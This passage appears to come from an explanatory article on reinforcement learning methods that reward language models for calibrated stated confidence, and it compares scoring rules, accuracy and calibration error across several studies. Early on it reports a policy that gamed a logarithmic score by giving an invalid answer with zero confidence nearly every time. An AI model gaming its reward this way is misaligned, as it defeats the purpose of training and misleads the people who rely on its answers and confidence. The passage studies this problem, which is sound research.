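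The logarithmic score is strictly proper but lacks this second property, because its penalty is unbounded and can outweigh the one point for correctness. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. An honest answer does better than that only if its chance of being right is above about 65%. Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a small guessing game, in which the policy saw at most five random draws and had to predict the next from five options, but could also give an invalid answer. With the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. With the squared penalty, it guessed right 34% of the time and had an ECE of 2%. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic score did not cause this collapse, but accuracy and calibration were slightly worse.

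The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the policy had real uncertainty to report. A program checked the answers by exact match. The last two columns are averages over six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other accuracy | Other ECE |
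|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% |
| Correctness only, confidence from a separate classifier | 63.0% | 7% | 53.9% | 24% |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error there. On unfamiliar questions, its calibration error was 21%, less than half the error from training on correctness alone but still large. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, RLCR and the separate classifier both reached an ECE of 10%, but the classifier distinguished correct from incorrect answers better (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). RLCR's advantage there is that it needs no second large model.

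A low ECE on a single test can also mislead. The policy trained only on correctness always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%, so it appeared to have excellent calibration on CommonsenseQA, where it was right about 90% of the time.

Damani and colleagues also used stated confidence instead of a reward model to choose among several answers. Weighting each answer's vote by its confidence gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote. It was also more accurate than picking the most confident answer, which is best-of-n with stated confidence as the score.

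### Follow-ups in 2026

Other groups have since found a larger drop in accuracy. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy was 40.0% with a reward for correctness alone and 32.8% with RLCR. The AIME has 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. Over five mathematics tests, the difference was 0.9 points, and ECE fell from 37% to 14% with RLCR.

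They attribute this drawback to a conflict during training. Confident answers are more often correct, so making correct answers more probable also raises average confidence, but correcting an overconfident policy requires lowering it. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' result, which describes the best possible policy rather than how training reaches it.

Ma and colleagues therefore train the two parts of the output separately. The correctness reward affects only the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward affects only the tokens that state the confidence, so the policy cannot raise its calibration reward by giving worse answers. Accuracy over the five tests was 60.8%, compared with 56.5% for RLCR, and ECE was slightly lower than RLCR's, at 12.8%.

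Their calibration reward nevertheless uses the absolute gap between the stated confidence and a target, which mixes the correctness of the answer with the share of correct answers in a group sampled for the same question. If the policy is right 70% of the time and both parts count equally, the target is 0.85 for a correct answer and 0.35 for an incorrect one. The average penalty is then 0.15 for stating 85% and 0.21 for stating 70%, so the mixture reduces the incentive to overclaim but does not remove it. Using the group's share alone would make 70% the best confidence to state. However, that version had a higher ECE (20.9%) in their experiments, perhaps because it does not reward the policy for distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones on the same question.

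*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) keeps the squared penalty and has the policy also state its confidence in the reasoning. It penalizes the squared difference between the two confidences when the answer is correct, and the squared confidence in the reasoning when the answer is incorrect. The table gives accuracy and ECE on mathematics.

| Policy | Correctness only | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9%, ECE 40% | 54.8%, ECE 22% | 56.5%, ECE 18% |
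| Qwen3-8B | 66.6%, ECE 32% | 66.0%, ECE 16% | 66.1%, ECE 15% |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5%, ECE 35% | 52.1%, ECE 29% | 56.7%, ECE 25% |

RLCR thus lowered accuracy by anywhere from less than one point to more than seven. On unfamiliar tasks, its ECE was 20 to 28%, compared with 16 to 19% for RL-ARC.

The extra terms make the reward improper by favoring understated confidence. With both weights set to 1, a policy with a 70% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating about 58%. This bias could account for part of the improvement on unfamiliar tasks, where policies tend to be overconfident.

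RLCR and its two successors check answers against known correct ones, so they use no learned reward model and cannot show whether one is calibrated. For open-ended requests without a known answer, a developer would have to use a reward model's rating instead, much as PPO-C does. Even a strictly proper scoring rule would then train the policy to predict that rating. A stated confidence of 90% would mean a 90% chance that the reward model rates the answer as good, including for answers that it overrates.
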